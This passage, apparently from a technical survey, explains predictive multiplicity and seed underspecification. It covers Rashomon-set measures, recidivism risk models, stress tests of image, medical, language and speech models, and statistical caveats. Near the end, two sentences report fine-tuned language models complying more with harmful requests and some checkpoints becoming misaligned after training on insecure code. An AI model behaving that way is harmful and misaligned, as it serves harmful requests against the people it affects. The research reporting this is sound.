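| 0, 1 | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Any two of these rules differ on two rows, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. If rule A is the baseline, rule D differs from it on the first row, rule C on the second, rule B on the third and all three on the fourth. The ambiguity is therefore 100 per cent, and a consensus rule, which predicts only when all four agree, would never make a prediction. Each rule misclassifies 25 points, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The problem is the model class, since a small decision tree would classify all 100 points correctly.

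### Ambiguity in recidivism prediction

Marx and colleagues also measured multiplicity on eight datasets of American defendants and prisoners. One comes from the COMPAS records, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 with an investigation of a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. This dataset has 5,380 people and 18 features, and the label is whether the person was rearrested. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7 per cent of the people in the training data.

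Ambiguity is computed by searching, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. The person is counted if that classifier's error is within ε of the baseline's. Discrepancy is computed by searching for the near-optimal classifier that disagrees with the baseline most often.

At ε = 1 per cent, a single rival changed about 17 per cent of the predictions, and ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction some rival would reverse, was 44 per cent. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. It can also differ between groups. In a dataset on rearrest for violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants, so a court that referred every case with conflicting predictions to a human would do so about twice as often for African-American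 defendants.

Marx and colleagues repeated the COMPAS measurement with a method that needed less computation, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in the strength of the penalty on large weights. This gave an ambiguity of 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent, far below the results of the full search. They conclude that such a pool can reveal multiplicity but shouldn't be used to rule it out.

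### A ceiling on discrepancy

If two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The inputs on which they disagree are therefore the ones that only the first gets wrong plus the ones that only the second gets wrong:

disagreement = L(f*) + L(f) − 2 × (share of inputs on which both are wrong)

A model in the Rashomon set has an error of at most L(f*) + ε, and the last term cannot be negative, so

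discrepancy ≤ 2L(f*) + ε

The ceiling also holds with more than two classes, because at least one of two disagreeing models is wrong. The 100-point table reaches its ceiling of 2 × 25 + 0 = 50 per cent because no two of the rules share a mistake. On the COMPAS data, the ceiling is 66.4 per cent, but the discrepancy is only about 17 per cent because the baseline and its rival mostly make the same mistakes. The rival's training error was 33.6 per cent, so by the formula both models are wrong about nearly 25 per cent of people, and deferring when the two disagree would catch none of those errors.

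When the baseline makes no errors and ε is 0, the ceiling is zero and so is the ambiguity, because models with no training errors cannot disagree on the training data. In the two-cue example, both measures are 0 per cent on the training objects and 100 per cent on the objects whose shape and colour do not match.

The same arithmetic applies to any labelled sample, including an ordinary held-out test set. Two image classifiers that each err on 1 per cent of test images can disagree on at most 2 per cent of them, however much they would disagree on images from another source. Two recidivism models that are each wrong a third of the time can disagree on up to two thirds of people. Multiplicity figures from ordinary test data therefore depend heavily on how much error the task leaves, and when the model class suits the task, most of that error is label noise. Ranking tasks by test-set ambiguity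 would put recidivism far above the two-cue problem, although the two-cue models are the ones that will conflict once the source of inputs changes. Detecting that kind of conflict requires running the models on inputs from the new source, as in the tests on shifted images in the next section. These inputs need no labels, because all the measures in this section compare predictions only with one another.

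Noise allows near-optimal models to disagree but does not determine where they disagree. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, found on synthetic data that their method marked the same region as ambiguous at several levels of label noise. They also illustrate their view with two classifiers that are each 80 per cent accurate and disagree on 29 per cent of the points. By the formula above, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of the points. Ali and colleagues argue that errors on which all near-optimal models agree can only come from noise, provided the model class is rich enough.

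This is plausible for inputs like the training data, but it fails under shift. In the faulty-instrument version of the two-cue example, the colour rule is the only member of the set at ε = 0.01. When the rule later mislabels a round blue object, the error comes from the shortcut, not from noise in that object's label.

### One dissenter is enough

Ambiguity can also be far too high to be useful. Suppose the baseline labels all 100 training points correctly, ε is 1 per cent, and the model class is flexible enough to fit any labelling. For each point, the class then contains a model that gets only that point wrong. This model's error is 1 per cent, so it belongs to the Rashomon set, and the ambiguity is 100 per cent. But no model in the set differs from the baseline on more than one point, so the discrepancy is 1 per cent. A consensus rule over this set would defer on every point, although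 each model labels at least 99 of the 100 points correctly.

Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one near-optimal model disagrees with the baseline model. If a model class is flexible enough to change any single prediction without changing the others, a tolerance of 1/n is enough to make all n examples ambiguous, and this tolerance shrinks as the dataset grows. Hsu and Calmon (2022) also warn in *Rashomon Capacity* that a small ε can still lead to a large ambiguity. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, so I expect the ambiguity of their full Rashomon set to be close to 100 per cent on almost any task. A lower figure reflects a restricted model class or an incomplete sample of models as well as the data.

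### Counting the dissenters

Other measures depend on how many models disagree. The simplest, pairwise disagreement, is the share of inputs on which two models f and g give different answers, (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)], averaged over all pairs in the set. It needs no baseline and gives the chance that two randomly chosen models differ on a random input. In the example with the flexible class, it is just under 2 per cent if each distinct labelling of the 100 points counts as one model.

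Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, apply the same idea to a single input. Their self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training procedure, trained on different samples of data, agree on that input. To estimate it, they train B models on random resamples of the training set, drawn with replacement. If B₀ of the models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, then

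self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value of 0.7 means a split of roughly 82 to 18. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, so any one forest's prediction for them was close to a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues propose that a system abstain when self-consistency is low.

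Cooper and colleagues count every model the training procedure returns, including any outside the Rashomon set. Self-consistency is therefore a property of the training procedure, like underspecification, and a perfectly self-consistent procedure can still produce wrong predictions.

Rare disagreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose again that 99 training runs in 100 return the colour rule and the other returns the shape rule. Self-consistency on a round blue object is then 0.98, the same as for every point in the example with the flexible class. The dissenting model is right about the round blue object and wrong about the point in the other example, but no measure of disagreement can distinguish these two cases. An engineer who ignores rare disagreement avoids many pointless deferrals but may discard the only model that learned the right rule.

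### When models give probabilities

Many models return a probability, which the system turns into a yes or no using a threshold such as 0.5. This step can hide disagreement. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an example with 400 points in which a baseline model and a competing model perform almost equally well and make the same yes/no prediction for every point. But for one point, the baseline model estimates the risk at 9.3 per cent and the competing model estimates it at 40 per cent. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 20 per cent would treat this person only under the competing model.

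They therefore define the viable prediction range of an input as

[ min over f in R(ε) of f(x), max over f in R(ε) of f(x) ]

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure disagreement about a person's risk as the range from the lowest to the highest value that a near-optimal model could assign, though some values in between may not be attainable. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities by counting a conflict only when the estimate changes by at least an amount the user chooses. In their experiments on synthetic data, multiplicity was more common for outliers near the class boundary, in datasets with more overlap between classes, and for minority groups.

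The threshold can also exaggerate disagreement. Hsu and Calmon point out that probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same but lead to opposite predictions. Their Rashomon capacity measures how far apart the probabilities are for a single input, with any number of classes:

capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w, min over q of Σ w(f) KL(f(x) ‖ q)

Here w is a set of weights, adding up to 1, on the near-optimal models, and q is a list of class probabilities that serves as a centre for their predictions. For given weights, one finds the centre with the smallest average KL divergence from the models' predictions, in bits, and then chooses the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible. The capacity is 1 when all the models give identical probabilities. It equals the number of classes when, for every class, some near-optimal model is certain of it. One can read the capacity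 as the number of classes among which the good models are effectively split.

The Rashomon Capacity is about 1.0002 for scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but 2 for the two yes/no predictions. It is about 1.07 for scores of 9.3 and 40 per cent, and about 1.37 for scores of 10 and 85 per cent, which lead to opposite predictions with some confidence. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the scores differ a lot, so these values need careful interpretation.

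Hsu and Calmon prove that with c classes, at most c models determine the capacity of an input, however many the Rashomon set contains. With two classes, these are the models with the lowest and highest estimates, so the capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range, not on how many models produce them. They found higher capacities by adversarially perturbing weights than by training 100 networks from different random starts.

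The table compares the measures on the examples so far, treating each rule's answer as a probability of 0 or 1.

| Measure | Four linear rules, 100 points | Flexible class, one error allowed | Two cues, training objects | Two cues, mismatched objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Discrepancy | 50% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 50% | 2% | 0% | 67% |
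| Self-consistency of each input | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rashomon capacity of each input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The 67 per cent and 0.33 in the last column are the most extreme values four models can produce, because two of the six pairs agree even when the models split evenly.

Adjusting models' probabilities after training can also change the measured disagreement. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) studied recalibration, which corrects a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, on nine credit-risk datasets. It measured disagreement by obscurity, the average rate at which the other near-optimal models contradict the baseline on an input. Recalibration reduced disagreement when the models' probabilities were systematically off, but could increase it when they were already accurate, because the correction fitted noise in a small sample and pushed some estimates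 across 0.5. A lender that sent applicants to a human when the models' yes/no predictions conflicted would then refer different applicants, although the underlying models had not changed.

### How many models are enough?

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on accuracy and transparency for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific people as well as overall. They propose measuring disagreement among near-optimal models as one way to do this. They also recommend that organisations using such a system involve a human when the models disagree strongly about a person.

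For each person, they measure the conflict ratio, which is the share of near-optimal models that give the minority prediction and runs from 0 to 0.5. For a whole dataset, they count the people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is ordinary ambiguity. A higher threshold excludes people on whom only a few models disagree with the rest. In the example with the flexible class, each point has a conflict ratio of about 1 per cent, so raising the threshold to 5 per cent lowers the ambiguity from 100 per cent to zero.

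Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how well a modest number of retrained models estimates these quantities. They used TreeFARMS to list every near-optimal sparse decision tree on a yes/no version of the COMPAS data. The list contained more than two million trees and had an ambiguity of 0.52. About 500 trees from ordinary training, with varied settings and resampled data, had an ambiguity of 0.48. The retrained trees also came close to the full list's ambiguity on two European datasets. At thresholds above zero, their estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

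Frohnapfel and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Heile and colleagues, who recovered little or none of the Rashomon set by resampling the data and refitting. Both results can be true, because one tree with a different prediction is enough to make a person's prediction ambiguous, and a tiny fraction of the trees can include such a tree for each person. Varying the training data is probably why Frohnapfel and colleagues did much better than Marx and colleagues did with 1,100 logistic regressions. In one of Frohnapfel and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, 200 trees trained on resampled data revealed more of the conflict than 10,000 trees trained on the same sample.

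That synthetic test also shows that resampling is good at finding conflict caused by label noise. Half of the points came from a region where both labels were equally likely, and Frohnapfel and colleagues treated an even split among the models there as the correct answer. But if the training algorithm prefers colour, resampling the two-cue data would reveal no conflict, because no resample contains a round object that is not red. Frohnapfel and colleagues caution that a conflict ratio of zero may mean only that the collected models are too alike.

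### Recidivism in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk-assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build possible replacements, each of which adds up whole-number points for 43 features of the inmate. They collected 78 near-optimal models at a tolerance of up to one percentage point and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

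Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave a random person the same prediction 91 per cent of the time, although the points they assigned to each feature varied widely. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of people.

Singh and Castillo compare this agreement with the worst case. If r of K models misclassify a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error, the total number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For example, if 78 models each err on 30 per cent of people, the average agreement could be as low as 57 per cent. The observed agreement is well above the worst case because the models tend to misclassify the same people, as the baseline and the competing model did on the COMPAS data.

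Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not lead to severe predictive multiplicity, and they contrast this with the earlier results on COMPAS. The contrast is weaker than it looks because their 91 per cent is pairwise agreement, while the 44 per cent in the study by Marx and colleagues is ambiguity. The comparable figure for Catalonia is the share of people on whom the 78 models did not all agree, which is slightly over 30 per cent. This is a lower bound because the 78 models are a sample, and Singh and Castillo leave an exact check for later work. They suggest that their extra requirements may also have reduced the disagreement, since they kept only models in which rehabilitation never raises the risk score and error rates differ little between groups.

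The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo tried giving every inmate the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigned, instead of referring the disputed cases to a human. This was correct for 71.2 per cent of the test set, against an average of 64.6 per cent for a single scoring system trained without the fairness search. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged fell from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, but the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Much of the gain in accuracy probably arose because 71 per cent of the people in the test set did not reoffend, while most of those in the training data did. Singh and Castillo treat disagreement between the models as doubt, and justify the policy by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

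## What do stress tests across random seeds show?

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether near-optimal models conflict on inputs from a new source, using models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records. They trained each model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and compared the runs on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that held-out testing does not check. Runs with almost the same held-out score often behaved differently on these tests.

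### The protocol

A stratified stress test splits the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy across them. A shifted test measures average accuracy on inputs from a different source, such as scans from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail that should not affect the model's output, such as the gender of a person in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes.

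The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed or another small, arbitrary detail.
2. Score every run on held-out data from the training distribution and confirm that the scores are nearly equal. This also catches runs that simply failed to train.
3. Run all the models on the stress tests.
4. Check that the variation in stress-test scores is large, unpredictable from the held-out scores, and systematic.

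"Large" means large compared with the variation in held-out scores, or with the differences between competing kinds of model. Predictability is checked with Spearman's rank correlation between held-out and stress-test scores, which is 1 when the two scores put the runs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. If the correlation were high, the runs would not be equivalent, and an engineer could find the best one from held-out scores. "Systematic" means that the runs differ by more than chance would explain.

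### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same model already trained on a much bigger set of images. They tested both groups on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

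| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 deviation | BiT accuracy | BiT deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy across runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corruptions. BiT, a bigger model trained on more data, was far more accurate under every corruption, but its runs still differed.

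Different runs have nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet but often disagree on individual images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16.0 per cent of ImageNet test images and 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet images. They disagreed on 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet images that show the same kinds of object as ObjectNet, which is a fairer baseline. Much of the increase reflects the greater difficulty of ObjectNet images. On both full datasets, the disagreement rate is about two thirds of the error rate.

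By these figures, a consensus rule that answered only when two ResNet-50 runs agreed would answer on 49.1 per cent of ObjectNet images. Both runs can be right on at most 25.9 per cent of images, so the rule would give a wrong answer on at least 23.2 per cent, which is nearly half of the answers given. On ordinary ImageNet images, it would give a wrong answer on at least 8.1 per cent of images, or at least 9.6 per cent of the answers given.

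### Are some seeds just lucky?

Some of the variation in test accuracy between runs doesn't reflect differences in model quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, and some runs passed 95 per cent. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The best quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

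The explanation is that a run's errors on different images are nearly independent, with each image having its own chance of being misclassified. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs got one image right and 60.7 per cent got another right. If these results were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent. A run's test accuracy is therefore like the average of 10,000 flips of coins with different biases, and it varies even if all the runs are equally good.

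Jordan subtracts this luck from the observed variance. If n is the number of test images and vᵢ is the variance across runs of the error on image i, then

true variance between runs = n/(n − 1) × [ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ ]

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, and the coin flips alone would produce 0.145. The true standard deviation is therefore about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points, so retraining many times and keeping the run with the best test score gains almost nothing.

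The spread in stress-test scores is evidence of underspecification only if it is not due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the runs. For ResNet-50, random errors would produce a spread at least as large about one time in five on ordinary ImageNet images (p = 0.203), but only about twice in a thousand on ObjectNet (p = 0.002). The BiT results have the same pattern, with p = 0.474 on ImageNet and below 0.001 on ObjectNet.

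Jordan's own experiments on shifted data show the same pattern. Across 1,000 runs of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet, 0.071 on a second set of photographs collected to match it, 0.179 on ObjectNet, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Among 50 runs, one would expect some pair to differ by more than a point in accuracy on the drawings. The two sets of results are compatible because seeds hardly affect average accuracy on the training distribution but affect accuracy more on shifted data.

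Jordan's analysis does weaken one of the four steps, though. If differences in clean accuracy are almost entirely luck, they cannot predict differences on a stress test, so the correlation should be near zero whether the stress-test differences are real or also luck. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the size of the variation and the permutation test.

### Why a shift exposes the seed

Jordan calls the reason for this unknown, but cites an analysis of logistic regression in which a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its starting weights. The same happens in the two-cue example if a model scores each object as w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour + b and learns by plain gradient descent. Shape and colour are equal on every training object, so each training step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. This difference doesn't affect the scores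 of training objects, but it equals the model's score for a round blue object minus its score for a red object that is not round.

D'Amour and colleagues analyse a richer case, a network whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. When the network and the dataset are both very large, any two draws of these weights lead to the same error on the training distribution. But for each draw there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples that network's error while hardly affecting a network with a different draw. Several such networks might expose this fault by disagreeing, which a single network could not do.

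### Medical models

Most of the medical experiments used far fewer runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial weights of the fine-tuning stage. Performance varied more across runs on 287 images from a type of camera left out of training than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and a statistical test that accounted for the different sample sizes gave p = 0.007. Two of the runs also assigned risk in nearly the same way for the four familiar cameras but very differently for the new one. A clinic that referred patients above a fixed risk would refer different people depending on the seed.

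The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more across ten runs within some skin types than it did overall, but the variation looked like chance for three of the four types tested, and the p-value for the fourth was 0.03. With four tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance more than one time in ten. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

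A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records shows a shortcut more clearly. Doctors usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other times for patients they are worried about, so the timing and choice of tests carry information about risk. These habits may differ at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs, and then changed the recorded time of day and deleted the blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more across versions. The changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in the seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times in each version.

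A version of the model trained without the timestamps did equally well on ordinary test data. An accurate model therefore did not need them, so this failure was not structural, at least for the time of day.

### Language models and gender stereotypes

For text, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The contrastive test compared a model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then correlated the difference between the ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that did not use gender stereotypes about professions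 would show no such correlation.

The models' ordinary scores on this task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second, so a model evidently does not need the stereotype to be accurate.

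Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model tended to behave alike, so the pretraining seed had already fixed part of their behaviour. An engineer who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it 20 times will see less variation than exists across pretraining seeds.

The group also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on one standard test set stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent across seeds. Scores varied much more on a stress test that breaks the common shortcut of assuming that sentences with many shared words agree in meaning, and their rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was only 0.07. The correlation was higher for some other stress tests, such as about 0.4 for inputs with spelling mistakes. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so a model that does well on one may easily do badly on another.

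### Arbitrary choices other than the seed

The genetic experiment by D'Amour and colleagues changed which genetic variants the models used, not the random seed. They built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so researchers usually group them and keep one from each group. One model used a standard method to choose the variants, and each of the others used a different random selection.

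All the models predicted about equally well for people similar to the mostly British group whose data was used to build them. Their performance varied far more among participants from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135. The standard method did slightly better than the random choices in the first population and no better in the second.

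Other work confirms that the source of randomness hardly affects how much trained networks differ, so fixing one source does little to make training repeatable. When Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a long training run, the final network disagreed with one trained without the change on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for two networks with entirely different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

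### Certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied the idea to a stricter test, certified robustness. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an input if a program can prove that no pixel change below a given size would alter its answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, stopping each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, and tried to certify each one on 100 test images.

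Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one perturbation size, the share of images certified as robust averaged 54.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. For detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

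Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's split-half experiment, with 50 images in each half. For the digits, the networks that were more robust on one half were also more robust on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. In Jordan's terms, the networks really differ, which is strong evidence of underspecification. For the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. They conclude that an engineer cannot rely on picking the most robust seed, but with ten networks and so few images, a low correlation may be partly noise.

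For all these figures, the program had five minutes per image, so a failure to certify may mean that it ran out of time, not that the network was fragile. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences in how easy the networks are to analyse, though it still affects users who need the proof.

### Comparing two methods

Seed variation also makes it harder to say that one method beats another. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness and found no confidence intervals in any of them. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and all of these gains were smaller than the largest standard deviations in Le and Cao's own experiments. The comparison is only suggestive because the papers used different networks, and often different data, from Le and Cao's.

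In medical imaging, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how often a reported lead is false. They start from the usual uncertainty caused by a limited test set and add the seed variance of each method:

total variance = test-set variance + δ₁² + δ₂²

With δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 percentage point, a typical value in the collected studies, methods generally had to differ by more than 3 points for the claim to be safe. Under the formula, testing on more patients cannot reduce the standard error below √2, or about 1.4 points. Even at that limit, a one-point lead would be false about 24 per cent of the time.

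These numbers are probably too pessimistic for ordinary test data. The values for δ come from studies with 16 to 188 test cases. Jordan's analysis predicts that much of the spread between seeds in such studies is noise from the small test set, and the simulation would then count some of that noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues accept that the variation may be smaller on larger test sets, but they expect differences within patient subgroups to persist.

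The problem also affects language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes using one run of each. When the researchers repeated a recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote.

### Newer language and speech models

Modern language models are much larger than BERT and ResNet-50, and retraining one many times is expensive, so seed studies of pretraining use small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a public collection made for such studies, with ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes.

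The largest such experiment here is in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), which trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on the new task of finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed cities from the two groups.

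The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 per cent, and two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions, with a median of 89 per cent, did not show which models would do well on the mixed questions either. Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of seven pretrained models with 14 different seeds, and the fine-tuning seed generally mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

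Another experiment tested the cause by training two poor models to copy the internal representations of one of the best. Their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to copy its outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent, although the outputs became more alike. Models can therefore agree closely on ordinary text and still differ in what they learn later. The cities are artificial, and only the copying experiment has a counterpart in ordinary language models, where copying representations also helped.

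Speech recognition gives a more realistic case. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with a 2-billion-parameter language component on 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which neurons were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings from the same source, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest held-out error had the highest error.

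The researchers checked whether the variation between seeds came from the choice of test recordings. They enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the sampling uncertainty nine times smaller but hardly changed the variation between seeds. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, for whom the system performed worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide.

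Doubling the training data to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed on most of the fairness measures without eliminating it. With a model four times larger, results from three seeds differed by 0.06 points on held-out recordings and by 2.66 points on Common Voice.

Size may help in another way, by bringing the predictions of differently seeded models closer together. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart such models' next-word predictions are. The predictions diverge partway through training, then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never do. The models agree more on common words than on rare ones, so their agreement is less reassuring about unusual inputs, which stress tests are meant to probe.

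Sometimes the seed changes only the size of an effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several language models five times each and measured how readily they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but one small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

### Why agreement between seeds proves little

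If two runs of a pipeline score equally on held-out data but differ on a stress test by more than chance can explain, this proves that the pipeline is underspecified for the behaviour tested, and further runs cannot change that. The difference does not show which run is right, or whether either is.

Agreement among all the runs does not similarly prove that the pipeline is well specified, because a small number of runs can easily miss a rare kind of model. In the table, the middle column gives the largest share of runs that could behave differently and still have a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The last column uses Yang and Park's results to give the chance of drawing none of the 15 models that reached 30 per cent.

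| Runs, all alike | Share that could still differ | Chance of missing every good model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 76% |
| 10 | 26% | 57% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.4% |

Five or ten runs are common in practice. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, trained 1,600 small image classifiers and estimated that an ensemble needs about 30 models to represent the training procedure reliably. They used ordinary test images for this estimate, and 30 models may not be enough for shifted ones.

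Testing more seeds does not reveal every near-optimal model, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a "conservative indicator" and expect that changing the optimiser, learning rate or data representation would reveal many more. When training stops also matters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a language model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

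The stress test may also miss the behaviour that matters. Without images from the fifth camera, the two retinal models would have looked interchangeable. If all the runs have learned the same shortcut, they will fail in the same way even on the right stress test.

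## Why can every trained model agree and be wrong?

Every training run can learn the same shortcut even when the Rashomon set contains the right rule. Which near-optimal rule a run finds depends on how the training algorithm searches. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. This search tends to find rules that use simple cues, a tendency called simplicity bias. When one cue is much simpler than the rest, nearly every run learns to use it, so the models agree even on inputs where they are all wrong.

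### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how simple each cue was. They measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. Their simplest cue is linear. Positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative ones from −1 to −0.1, so the boundary needs only one piece. With a "five-slab" cue, the two classes occupy five alternating intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

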